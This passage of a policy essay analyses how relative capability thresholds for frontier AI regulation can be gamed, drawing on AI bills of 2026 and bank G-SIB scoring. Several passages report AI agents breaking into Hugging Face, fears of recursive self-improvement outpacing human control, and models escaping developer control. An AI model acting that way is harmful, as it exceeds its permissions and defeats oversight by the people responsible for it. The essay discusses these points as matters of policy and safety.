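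A line that rises with the top score can also encourage the leader to release a stronger flagship sooner. Large developers sell several models at different prices, and some duties apply to each model separately. Suppose the leader's flagship scores 110, which puts the line at 104, and its cheaper model scores 107. The cheaper model is covered. If the leader then releases a flagship that scores 114, the line rises above 107, and the leader no longer has to test the cheaper model or report on it. If the regulator counts very small releases, a leader could even offer an expensive flagship to a handful of customers mainly to exempt the product that earns most of its money.

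### The ratchet effect

Targets that depend on past performance can discourage good performance. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Martin Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise whose manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above a target. When the enterprise exceeds its target, planners raise the next one by a fraction λ of the excess.

One more unit this year earns b. It also raises next year's target by λ, and the target after that by λ(1 − λ), because next year's excess is now smaller. The effect keeps fading in this way. If the interest rate is r, the lost future bonuses are worth b × λ/(r + λ) today, so the extra unit is really worth

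b × r/(r + λ)

If the bonus is $100 for each extra unit, the interest rate is 10 per cent and planners add half of any excess to the target, an extra unit is worth about $17 to the manager. The manager would do better to produce less and keep the target low.

The ratchet effect appears when a law requires covered developers to match the best safeguards in use. A leader that invents a better safeguard then has to keep using it, even if it later turns out to be expensive, because the regulator now knows it can be done. A company that expects this may choose not to deploy the safeguard. A distance rule doesn't have this effect on the leader, which has the same duties at 114 as at 110 and loses nothing when the line rises.

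### Profiting from a tougher standard

A tougher standard can benefit a leading developer because it also raises rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can gain from a measure, such as government regulation, that makes its own production more expensive, provided it hurts competitors more. The firm can profit at once without driving anyone out of business, whereas a firm that sells below cost to ruin its rivals loses money first and hopes to recover it later.

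The leader gains when

Δp > Δa

Δp is how much more the leader can charge while selling the same amount, and Δa is the rise in its average cost. Suppose the leader sells 500 million units of service a year at $10 each, and a new safeguard costs it 10 cents a unit and its rivals 40 cents. If the rivals raise their prices enough for the leader to charge 20 cents more without losing sales, the leader earns an extra 10 cents a unit, or $50 million a year.

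A safeguard that runs on every query raises the cost of serving each customer, so it affects prices. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that filters for dangerous requests added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of running a model. A leader that had found a way to run such filters more cheaply would gain from a rule requiring everyone to use them. An annual audit doesn't affect prices in the same way, but it may keep a small company from entering the market.

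Some standards burden one kind of rival far more than another. For example, a duty to monitor all use would in effect forbid open-weight models, though it might still be justified for a model that can help with biological weapons. More generally, a tougher standard can enrich the leader and also make the public safer. It does harm when the practice it requires burdens rivals heavily and does little to protect the public.

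Steven Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006) combines the ratchet effect and rivals' costs in a model where a regulator tightens its standard once a firm has shown that compliance can be cheaper. If firms considered only their own future costs, they would innovate less. But when a few firms compete for the same customers, one may innovate to bring about the tighter standard because its rivals will find it harder to meet.

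Under a relative trigger, this strategy works only against rivals the trigger covers. If it covers models within six points of the leader, a leader at 114 can't burden a rival at 105 with a tougher standard, because that rival has no duties under the rule. The further the leader pulls ahead, the fewer competitors it can burden this way. A company that wanted to use regulation against smaller rivals would therefore prefer a low fixed floor to a relative trigger.

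### Standards that the best performers set

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, closely resembles the situation in Puller's model. Officials find the most energy-efficient product in a category, allow for expected technical progress, and set the result as the target that each manufacturer's average must meet several years later. A company that makes a much more efficient refrigerator can therefore determine the target for the whole industry.

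The Energy Conservation Center, Japan, reported that refrigerators became 55 per cent more efficient under the programme between 1998 and 2004. Officials had expected about 30 per cent. If manufacturers had mainly feared the next target, they would hardly have gone so far past the current one. However, they helped to set the targets and may have kept them easy, and customers pay for appliances that use less electricity. We also can't tell from the figures whether any company was trying to put a rival at a disadvantage.

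Officials could limit a single leader's effect on the standard by ignoring products that relied on special technology. When they set fuel-economy targets for 2015, they left out hybrid cars, so Toyota's large lead in hybrids didn't become a requirement for other carmakers. Manufacturers instead gamed the targets by making vehicles heavier.

The US Clean Air Act spreads influence over the standard across more firms. Since 1990, limits on toxic emissions from existing plants have had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent. In a category with 50 plants, that average covers six plants. If each of the six emits 10 tonnes and one cuts its emissions to 4, the average falls only to 9. But new plants have to match the best-controlled similar plant, so the same cut would lower their limit to 4 tonnes.

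Congress also told the Environmental Protection Agency to exclude from the average any plant that first reached the strictest achievable emission rate within 18 months before the agency proposes a limit, or within 30 months before it makes the limit final, whichever is later. A company therefore can't use a last-minute breakthrough to tighten the limit on its competitors, and it knows that a new improvement won't immediately count against it. The agency reviews its limits every eight years, but the courts have held that it doesn't have to recalculate the average, so improvements made after a limit is set don't automatically tighten it.

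The averaging would work less well for frontier AI because there are so few leading developers. In categories with fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act averages the best five, which in frontier AI might be every developer. Suppose five developers block 99, 97, 96, 94 and 90 per cent of dangerous requests in a standard test. A rule based on the best would require 99 per cent, and one based on the average would require 95.2. If the leader improves to 99.9 per cent, the rule based on the best rises to 99.9, but the average rises only to about 95.4. Averaging stops the leader from setting the standard alone, but it also lets developers settle for much weaker protection than they know is possible.

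California's SB 53 gives a leading developer little direct power over the standard its rivals face. It requires large developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". One company can't create a consensus alone, but it can do a lot to shape one, particularly if it employs many of the people who write the standards.

### An export control that an open model could lift

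For a few months, a US export rule let developers of open-weight models raise the threshold that developers of closed models faced. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The requirement didn't apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one.

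The rule therefore combined a fixed floor with a relative trigger that compared models with the best open-weight model. Improving a closed model didn't raise the line, but anyone could raise it by publishing the weights of a better open model, including a company outside the United States.

At the time, the exemption made no practical difference. The largest open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the floor of 10^26. If Meta had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and officials had compared models by compute, every closed model between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have been exempt from the control.

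Comparing models by capability would have given followers much more influence. If the rule had survived until 2026 and used Epoch AI's index, Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K2.5 would have lifted the export controls on the weights of Grok 4, a closed model from the American competitor xAI, because Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher. Comparing models by compute would have kept Grok 4 under control.

A closed developer could have freed one of its own models in the same way, by publishing another that was at least as powerful. But it would have given away something close to the product it wanted to protect, so this would have made sense mainly for a company that could spare an old flagship and had several weaker models to sell abroad. A chip or hosting company that profits from foreign data centres would have had a better reason to publish an open model, because it could have raised the line while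 losing little revenue.

The exemption made sense for an export control, which is meant to keep a capability from foreign rivals. Withholding a model does little to achieve that when a better one is free to download. That reasoning doesn't apply to safety duties, which can still prevent harm among the many users who never try the untested alternative.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. Nobody had time to exploit the exemption, so the case is evidence of how such a line works, but not of how often companies would try to move it.

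### The dispute over a line at 10^25

The developer with the most to gain or lose from a law can also try to write it. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish risk reports every six months, hire an independent evaluator and secure their models against theft. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that only a few companies would meet the criteria.

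On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked it in a post the next day. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

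Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and argued that well-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. His argument applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to Anthropic.

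The bill's reach in Silicon Valley depends on whether it keeps the money test. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the draft keeps the framework's money test, it exempts a startup with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, however much compute the startup uses. It also exempts any company that builds on someone else's model and never trains a large one. The claim that the bill would reach "most of Silicon Valley" is then a large exaggeration. If the draft relies on compute alone, Sacks has a much better case, since Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

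Even the revenue test could eventually cover companies that trail the leaders, because the framework adjusts the cutoff only for inflation. A company that takes in $60 million this year and triples its revenue annually will pass the $500 million cutoff in two years. It would hardly be small by then, but it might still be far from the frontier.

Sacks's factor of 100 is harder to defend. By Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were less than ten times above the proposed line of 10^25. A line at 10^26, as in the state laws, would therefore miss most of Anthropic's recent models. If Anthropic had wanted to burden only its competitors, it would have had little reason to ask for the lower line.

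The change in the financial threshold is also modest evidence against the accusation. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a cutoff of roughly $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending on research or capital. The 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million, which exempts smaller rivals. The evidence is only modest because California had settled on $500 million in the meantime, and Anthropic may simply have followed it.

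Sacks, a venture capitalist, has his own interest in a higher line, which helps startups and their investors. That interest doesn't make his argument wrong, any more than Anthropic's position makes its proposal wrong.

### The opposite complaint about the same bill

Safety advocates attacked the draft for demanding too little. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads like a victory of Anthropic's business interests over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack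 or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Hashim and Stanciuc's accounts of the draft allow it to be compared with what Anthropic had publicly recommended four months earlier.

| | Public framework, June | Leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The government publishes standards, explores licensing and could assign highly rated evaluators at random | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the developer can pay them |
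| Blocking a model | A range of options, from direct agency orders to lawsuits | Commerce has to persuade a federal court, which gives its view no deference |
| State laws | They stand unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | The bill overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Later changes | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly a wider role for agency rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

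The draft is weaker on evaluators, state law and later changes. Going through the courts was one of the framework's options, so on that point Anthropic chose the option that best protects developers while still fitting its public position.

The safety advocates' charge partly undercuts Sacks's. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that unlicensed auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If he is right, the duties will be cheap to meet and startups will have little to fear. Both complaints can still be partly right, because a law with a wide reach and light duties costs a large company almost nothing, shields it from stricter state laws and leaves smaller companies with some extra paperwork.

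*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents Cimino's defence at length. Cimino wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needs a guard against abuse, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, among other things.

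Mowshowitz replies that the government needs to be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He adds that officials had already done roughly this with Anthropic's Fable 5, through an improvised process he calls terrible. That episode suggests a motive other than raising rivals' costs, since a company that has received an arbitrary order has good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim similarly explains the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted.

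### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive has meanwhile asked for much more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. It could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

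In the essay, Amodei also says companies would use the extra time to study how models fail. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Current models show many of the relevant failures, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

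Under the plan, each company would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent agreement. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that each side can verify the other's compliance.

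In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. By then, Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress after a campaign in which voters had shown they were unhappy about AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

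The November essay is also firmer than the October draft about state law and liability. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead of government approval. Amodei answers that liability is necessary but not enough.

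### The commercial advantage in slowing down

Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. Whether they do so is a weak test of their sincerity, because a leader that slows down alone gives up its position to the next company, and the frontier soon moves at its old pace again. A company that cared only about safety would therefore want its rivals to slow down too, as would one that cared only about profit.

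A slowdown deserves the most suspicion when it applies to every leading company at once. Suppose one company scores 114 and its main rival 111, and each spends $280 million a month to gain a point. If both agree to advance half as fast and their spending falls in proportion, each saves $140 million a month and the gap stays at three points. Companies in many industries would welcome such an agreement, which is why antitrust law usually forbids it. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging".

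One sentence in the September essay is open to this reading. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic can take that as an admission, but it can equally describe how to solve a collective problem, since companies are more likely to accept a slowdown if none of them loses by it.

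In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that safety concerns motivate the proposal, but argues that slower progress would also solve several business problems that he attributes to how fast models improve. He had earlier expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn high profits by tying their models closely to the software that runs them. He is now less sure, because Microsoft has built its own software that can switch between its own models, those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and open ones. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) goes further and suggests that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

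These arguments show that pacing could be profitable, but they are weak evidence that profit is the reason for it, because a leading company would gain some commercial benefit from almost any rule that applied to its competitors. Amodei's own account is weakened by his admission that leading the field speeds it up, as well as giving Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers those practices still far from adequate.

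### Evidence that could separate safety from advantage

A company that wanted to protect its position would push for a limit on speed rather than on capability, so the form of limit it supports would help reveal its motive. A limit on speed preserves every company's place, as in the example above, while a limit on capability lets rivals catch up. If no company may go beyond 116, the leader at 114 reaches the limit in two months and its rival at 111 reaches it in five, by which time the leader has lost its whole lead.

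Anthropic has proposed both. Amodei's principles include a speed limit, though its stated target is AI that builds its own successors. The common limits Kaplan described would apply to capability levels, so a leader would lose its advantage unless it also reached the safety milestones first. Anthropic might well reach them first, because it invests heavily in safety research. It would help to know whether other companies could also meet the milestones using their own methods.

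Duties that fall mainly on the leader are harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic's decision to host METR is some evidence of sincerity, though a company can redact what evaluators find and end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The bills that appeared in December are a stronger test of sincerity, because the SAFE AI Act is close to what Amodei asked for and the MONITOR Act would require a licence for releases. If Anthropic supported provisions like these when they had a real chance of passing, it would be accepting a heavy burden. If it praised them in public but asked congressional offices for the October version, that would be strong evidence of self-interest.

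Private documents are informative for the same reason. The leaked draft was weaker than the public framework in ways that suited Anthropic, and it is the best evidence so far that the company's commercial interests shape what it asks for. But it suggests that Anthropic wanted lighter duties and more protection from the government, and it contains hardly any evidence of a plan to burden smaller rivals. Internal estimates of what a proposal would cost competitors would be much more direct evidence about Sacks's charge, if a court case or another leak revealed them.

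A law's effects would eventually provide another kind of evidence. If developers just above the line left the market, prices rose and serious incidents continued at the same rate, the law would have raised rivals' costs for little benefit, even if everyone who wrote it had been sincere. If incidents fell and new companies kept entering the market, the leaders' gains from the law would matter much less.

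## What happened when banks were regulated by their share of the total

No AI law has used a relative trigger for long enough to have measurable effects, but bank regulators have used one for years. In 2011, the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, developed a method for identifying global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the whole financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Whether a bank counts as a G-SIB, and how much extra capital it needs, depends on its share of the world's largest banks' total business. The extra capital requirements began in 2016 and reached their full size in 2019.

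### How the Basel score works

The committee scores each bank once a year.

1. Each large bank reports twelve amounts, called indicators, in five categories. These are size, cross-border activity, dealings with other financial firms, complexity (which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value), and services such as payments that customers would struggle to replace.
2. For each indicator, the committee adds up the amounts for a sample of about 80 banks and divides each bank's amount by the total. It expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of 1 per cent.
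3. It takes a weighted average. Each category counts for 20 per cent, divided among the indicators in it. Size has only one indicator, so that indicator has a weight of 20 per cent.
4. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB.
5. G-SIBs go into buckets 100 points wide. From 130 to 229 points, the extra capital is 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. It rises by half a percentage point per bucket up to the fourth, and by a full point after that.

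In symbols, with a weight w for each indicator,

score = 10,000 × sum of (w × bank's amount / sample total)

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2018) revised the method but kept its basic structure. A thirteenth indicator, for trading volume, was due to take effect in 2021.

A bank with exposures of $1 trillion scores 125 on the size indicator if the sample total is $80 trillion. If its rivals shrink and the total falls to $70 trillion, its score rises to 143, though the bank itself hasn't changed. Size counts for a fifth of the overall score, so this alone adds about 3.6 points. But if the bank starts at 125 on every indicator and its rivals shrink all their business in the same way, its overall score also rises to 143. It then passes the cut-off and needs extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

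A share-based trigger compares each bank with the whole group, whereas a ranking rule, a distance rule or a time window compares a firm with the leader or the Nth firm. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the banks can't all lower their scores at once. If every bank shrinks by a tenth, no score changes. If one bank stays the same size while the others shrink, its score rises, which is why Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, argue that each bank's attempts to lower its score give the others more reason to do the same. Naylor (2024) adds that even a few banks can distort everyone's requirements in this way.

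### What banks do at the end of the year

Ten of the original twelve indicators, worth nearly 87 per cent of the score, measure the balance sheet only on the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank can therefore shrink its balance sheet in December and expand it again in January, a practice known as window dressing. Repurchase agreements, or repos, make this easy. In a repo, one firm sells a security to another and agrees to buy it back, often within days, so a bank can let many of these deals lapse just before the reporting date.

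*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018) used confidential supervisory data to estimate quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks. It compared G-SIBs with other banks that had to report their indicators, and with smaller banks that did not. Garcia and colleagues later did much the same with 166 banks from across the European Union.

| | Behn and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
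|---|---|---|
| Period | 2014 to 2017 | 2014 to early 2020 |
| G-SIBs in the sample | 8 | 13 |
| Year-end fall for all banks | 2.3 points | about 5 points |
| Further fall for other reporting banks | 3.2 points | about 4 points |
| Total fall for G-SIBs | about 14 points | about 20 points |

Twenty points is about 7 per cent of the average G-SIB's score in the larger study, but some banks cut their scores by more than 70 points. Garcia and colleagues estimate that, without the year-end fall, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year. Ten would have been in a higher bucket, and three that stayed off the list would have been added to it. Together, the 13 banks avoided about €31 billion of capital. Several of them dropped into a lower bucket every December and were back above the boundary by March.

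The estimates involve some guesswork, because sample totals exist only for year-ends and the researchers couldn't see what banks outside Europe did in other quarters. If those banks also shrank every December, the European banks' shares in other quarters were smaller than the study assumed. Garcia and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the totals fell by 15 per cent at each year-end. They still found 11 banks that had escaped a higher requirement, or 5 when they estimated the scores for the year-end as well as for the other quarters.

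Banks with more to gain responded more, as the holding-back condition predicts. Behn and colleagues found larger falls among reporting banks that had been within 20 or 30 points of a bucket boundary the year before. Banks that did a lot of repo business, and so could shrink quickly, cut their scores by about 7 points more than others. In the later study, G-SIBs with little capital to spare cut theirs more than other G-SIBs did.

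Some G-SIBs gained nothing from a lower score, because their national regulators already required at least as much extra capital for other reasons. These banks behaved no differently from reporting banks that weren't G-SIBs.

### Other reasons for a year-end fall

Banks were shrinking in December long before the Basel score existed. Garcia and colleagues cite accusations of window dressing from the years after the American Civil War. Taxes, deposit insurance contributions and other bank regulations can depend on the year-end balance sheet. Customers may also want to hold cash or close positions at that time of year, which would shrink a bank even if it wasn't trying to shrink.

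Comparing G-SIBs with other banks rules out causes that affect all banks equally, but not those that affect G-SIBs more. G-SIBs do far more business in derivatives, for example. Their scores also averaged 274 points in the larger study, against 16 for the other banks, so the same percentage fall takes many more points off a G-SIB. The estimate of their extra fall is also imprecise because there are only 13 G-SIBs, and its 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to 24 points.

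Comparisons among G-SIBs are therefore more convincing. Ordinary seasonal business wouldn't obviously fall more at G-SIBs that are short of capital, or less at those where the national surcharge is the one that applies. Compared with other American banks, G-SIBs in the United States mainly cut their derivatives at year-end, and Garcia and colleagues report that this became more pronounced after the G-SIB rules arrived.

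In its own research, the Basel Committee attributed around half of the year-end contractions to window dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The trade group GFMA and two other industry bodies described the behaviour as merely "perceived" in their response to the committee. Half seems a reasonable working figure, and it means a regulator who treated every December fall as gaming would accuse many banks unfairly.

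There is also some evidence that the score has worked as intended. Behn and colleagues found that, apart from the yearly dips, euro area G-SIBs' scores fell gradually over the period, which they attribute to the framework. This is weaker evidence than the year-end pattern, because a bank's share can also fall when banks elsewhere grow faster.

### Averaging over the year

In its March 2024 consultation, *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report most indicators as averages over the year. It considered daily, monthly and quarterly figures, and saw advantages in daily ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024).

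Suppose a bank cuts its derivatives by 10 per cent for the last two weeks of December. Its reported amount for that indicator falls by 10 per cent if the regulator uses the year-end figure, but by only about 0.4 per cent if the regulator uses a daily average over the year. To get the full reduction under averaging, the bank would have to stay smaller all year, which is what the regulator wants. Averaging also helps when the bank isn't trying to game the rule. *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) raises concerns about seasonal patterns as well as window dressing, since either can make a year-end figure misleading.

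The proposal has not yet become an international standard. The consultation closed in June 2024, and American regulators were still describing the idea as a consultation two years after it appeared. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes an American version. G-SIBs would report daily averages for items they can easily adjust, such as derivatives and trading securities, and monthly averages for items such as hard-to-value assets.

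The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise the Basel scores of American G-SIBs by 2 to 3 per cent, mostly because of derivatives. That is probably an underestimate, because it relies on quarter-end figures and banks also shrink before the end of each quarter. Even so, the effect on scores is modest for a practice the committee considers unacceptable. Averaging may do more to help markets, because customers find it harder to borrow and trade when big banks withdraw from repos and derivatives at the same time.

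Nobody can yet measure how averaging affects the Basel score, but it has worked elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared after regulators made more use of quarterly averages. Behn and colleagues note that euro area banks window dress more than other banks, largely because reporting rules differ. American banks, for example, had to calculate their leverage exposures daily, while European banks reported theirs at the end of each quarter.

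### Fixed coefficients in the United States

Averaging makes a bank's own figures harder to distort, but the bank's score still depends on what its rivals do. In 2015 the Federal Reserve removed some of that dependence. An American bank still becomes a G-SIB by scoring at least 130 under the Basel approach, which US rules call method 1. It then calculates a second score under method 2 and must hold the higher of the two extra capital requirements that result.

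Method 2 drops the category for services that are hard to replace and adds a measure of short-term borrowing from financial markets. For the other categories, it multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve derived from the sample totals at the end of 2012 and 2013. If the total in the earlier example were fixed at $80 trillion, the bank with $1 trillion of exposures would score 125 on size no matter how much its rivals shrank.

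The Federal Reserve wanted banks to be able to predict their requirements and know how to lower them. Banks seem to have used that knowledge, since Method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year-end. This suggests that fixed coefficients protect a bank's score from its rivals' decisions but still leave the bank a reason to keep its score down. They may even make that easier, because a bank that knows exactly where the boundary is doesn't need a buffer.

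To reduce the gain from dropping just below a boundary, the Federal Reserve has proposed replacing the 100-point bands in method 2 with 20-point bands. Each step would then add 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge instead of 0.5. For a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, dropping just below a boundary would save $1.5 billion of capital, compared with $7.5 billion now. A bank would still gain by lowering its score, but much less from the last few points needed to cross a boundary.

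### The drift of a fixed score

Fixed coefficients create a different problem when the economy grows. Suppose every bank in the earlier example grows by 5 per cent a year. After ten years, the bank has $1.63 trillion of exposures. Its share is unchanged, so it still scores 125 under the Basel approach, but it scores 204 if the total is fixed at $80 trillion.

From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 per cent in total, while their method 1 scores fell by 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve concludes that part of the rise reflects growth and inflation rather than greater danger from the banks. It has proposed dividing most of the method 2 coefficients by 1.2 and then lowering them each year in line with the growth of the US economy in current dollars. It also considered three other corrections.

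| Adjustment to the coefficients | Average change in the surcharge | Change in total surcharge capital |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2 (the proposal) | −0.4 percentage points | −10% |
| Adjust for inflation since 2015 | −0.6 points | −18% |
| Update to the latest sample totals | −0.3 points | −2.4% |
| Adjust for growth relative to a reference bank | −0.7 points | −22% |

All four estimates include other changes in the proposal, such as averaging. For the proposal itself, the reduction comes to $23 billion.

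Large banks think this is too little. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* argues for adjusting the coefficients for all economic growth since the end of 2012, which comes to 91 per cent. That would make the average surcharge 1.7 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent now and 2.3 per cent under the proposal. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an article on Risk.net, criticises the proposal for going too far. It points out that only updating the sample totals would cut surcharge capital by 2.4 per cent rather than 10 per cent. It also calculates that if the Federal Reserve had linked the coefficients to economic growth from 2015, they would have fallen by 39.4 per cent by 2025.

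The two sides disagree about what a bank's size should be compared with. The sample totals have grown by less than 20 per cent on average since the Federal Reserve set the coefficients, far less than the American economy. A bank that kept pace with other large banks has therefore become smaller relative to the economy but not relative to its peers. The economy is the better comparison if the concern is whether the country could absorb the bank's failure, while the sample is better if the concern is whether other banks could take over its business. Using the economy also has a practical advantage, because no bank can change that benchmark by shrinking in December.

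Changing a formula also causes disputes among the covered banks. Method 2 currently divides a bank's short-term market borrowing by its risk-weighted assets, and the proposal would drop the division. That would lower this part of the score for banks with relatively few risk-weighted assets and raise it for those with many. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase and Bank of America object to the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support it. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the surcharge rules.

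### How far banks resemble AI developers

The closest similarity between the bank and AI rules is that a firm's duties can change because of what other firms do. But a single rival has little effect on a bank's score. If one rival in the $80 trillion sample cuts its exposures by $100 billion, the bank that scored 125 scores 125.2. Under a distance rule for AI, a leader that gains a point raises the threshold by a full point for everyone. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, each would have much more influence over the others' duties than a bank has, so the banking evidence probably understates that problem.

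Reporting dates also matter in both industries, but developers would have to exploit them differently. A bank can let its repos lapse and replace them a week later at little cost, whereas a developer that weakened a trained model for a week should expect customers to notice. The developer could instead delay a release until just after the regulator had measured the field, or move part of a training run into the next reporting period. The year-end studies are therefore better evidence that developers would change when they train or release models than that they would sell weaker models all year.

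Gaming by AI developers would be much harder to detect than gaming by banks. Banks have audited accounts and report to supervisors every quarter, so researchers could compare December with September and March. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals, the cut-off and each bank's indicators, so a bank can check its own score and those of its rivals. AI developers have no common accounting rules for compute or capability, and some of their best models are unreleased.

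Bank balance sheets also change slowly. Method 2 scores took five years to rise by 18 per cent, and the Federal Reserve is only now correcting them. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by 18 per cent in about six weeks. A fixed coefficient that lasted a decade in banking would be badly out of date in AI within months. A yearly average would mix models from different stages of the technology.

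A small bank can't become systemically important just by copying a large one, because it also needs the deposits, loans and customers, but an AI follower can copy much of a leader's capability. We can therefore learn little from the Basel score about followers that become dangerous while staying exempt. The best reason for using relative scores in banking also doesn't apply to AI. A bank that becomes a smaller part of the financial system may be easier to replace if it fails, but an AI model that falls behind is as dangerous as before.

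## Whether a fixed floor removes the advantage of following

If a model stays as dangerous when better ones appear, the natural remedy is a fixed threshold. Suppose the law in the running example replaces its six-point margin with a rule that covers every model scoring at least 110 on the capability index. The leader starts at 100 and gains a point a month, so its duties begin in month 10. The follower with the eight-month lag, which the distance rule never covered, reaches 110 in month 18, and its duties begin then.

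| | Today | Month 10 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 110 | 118 | 136 |
| Follower 8 months behind | 92 | 102 | 110 | 128 |
| Covered if the line is 6 points behind the leader | leader | leader | leader | leader |
| Covered if the line stays at 110 | nobody | leader | both | both |

If the floor is F and the leader scores L today and gains r points a month, the leader's duties begin after (F − L)/r months. The duties of a follower ℓ months behind begin ℓ months after that. A higher floor delays both dates, but the gap between them is always ℓ months.

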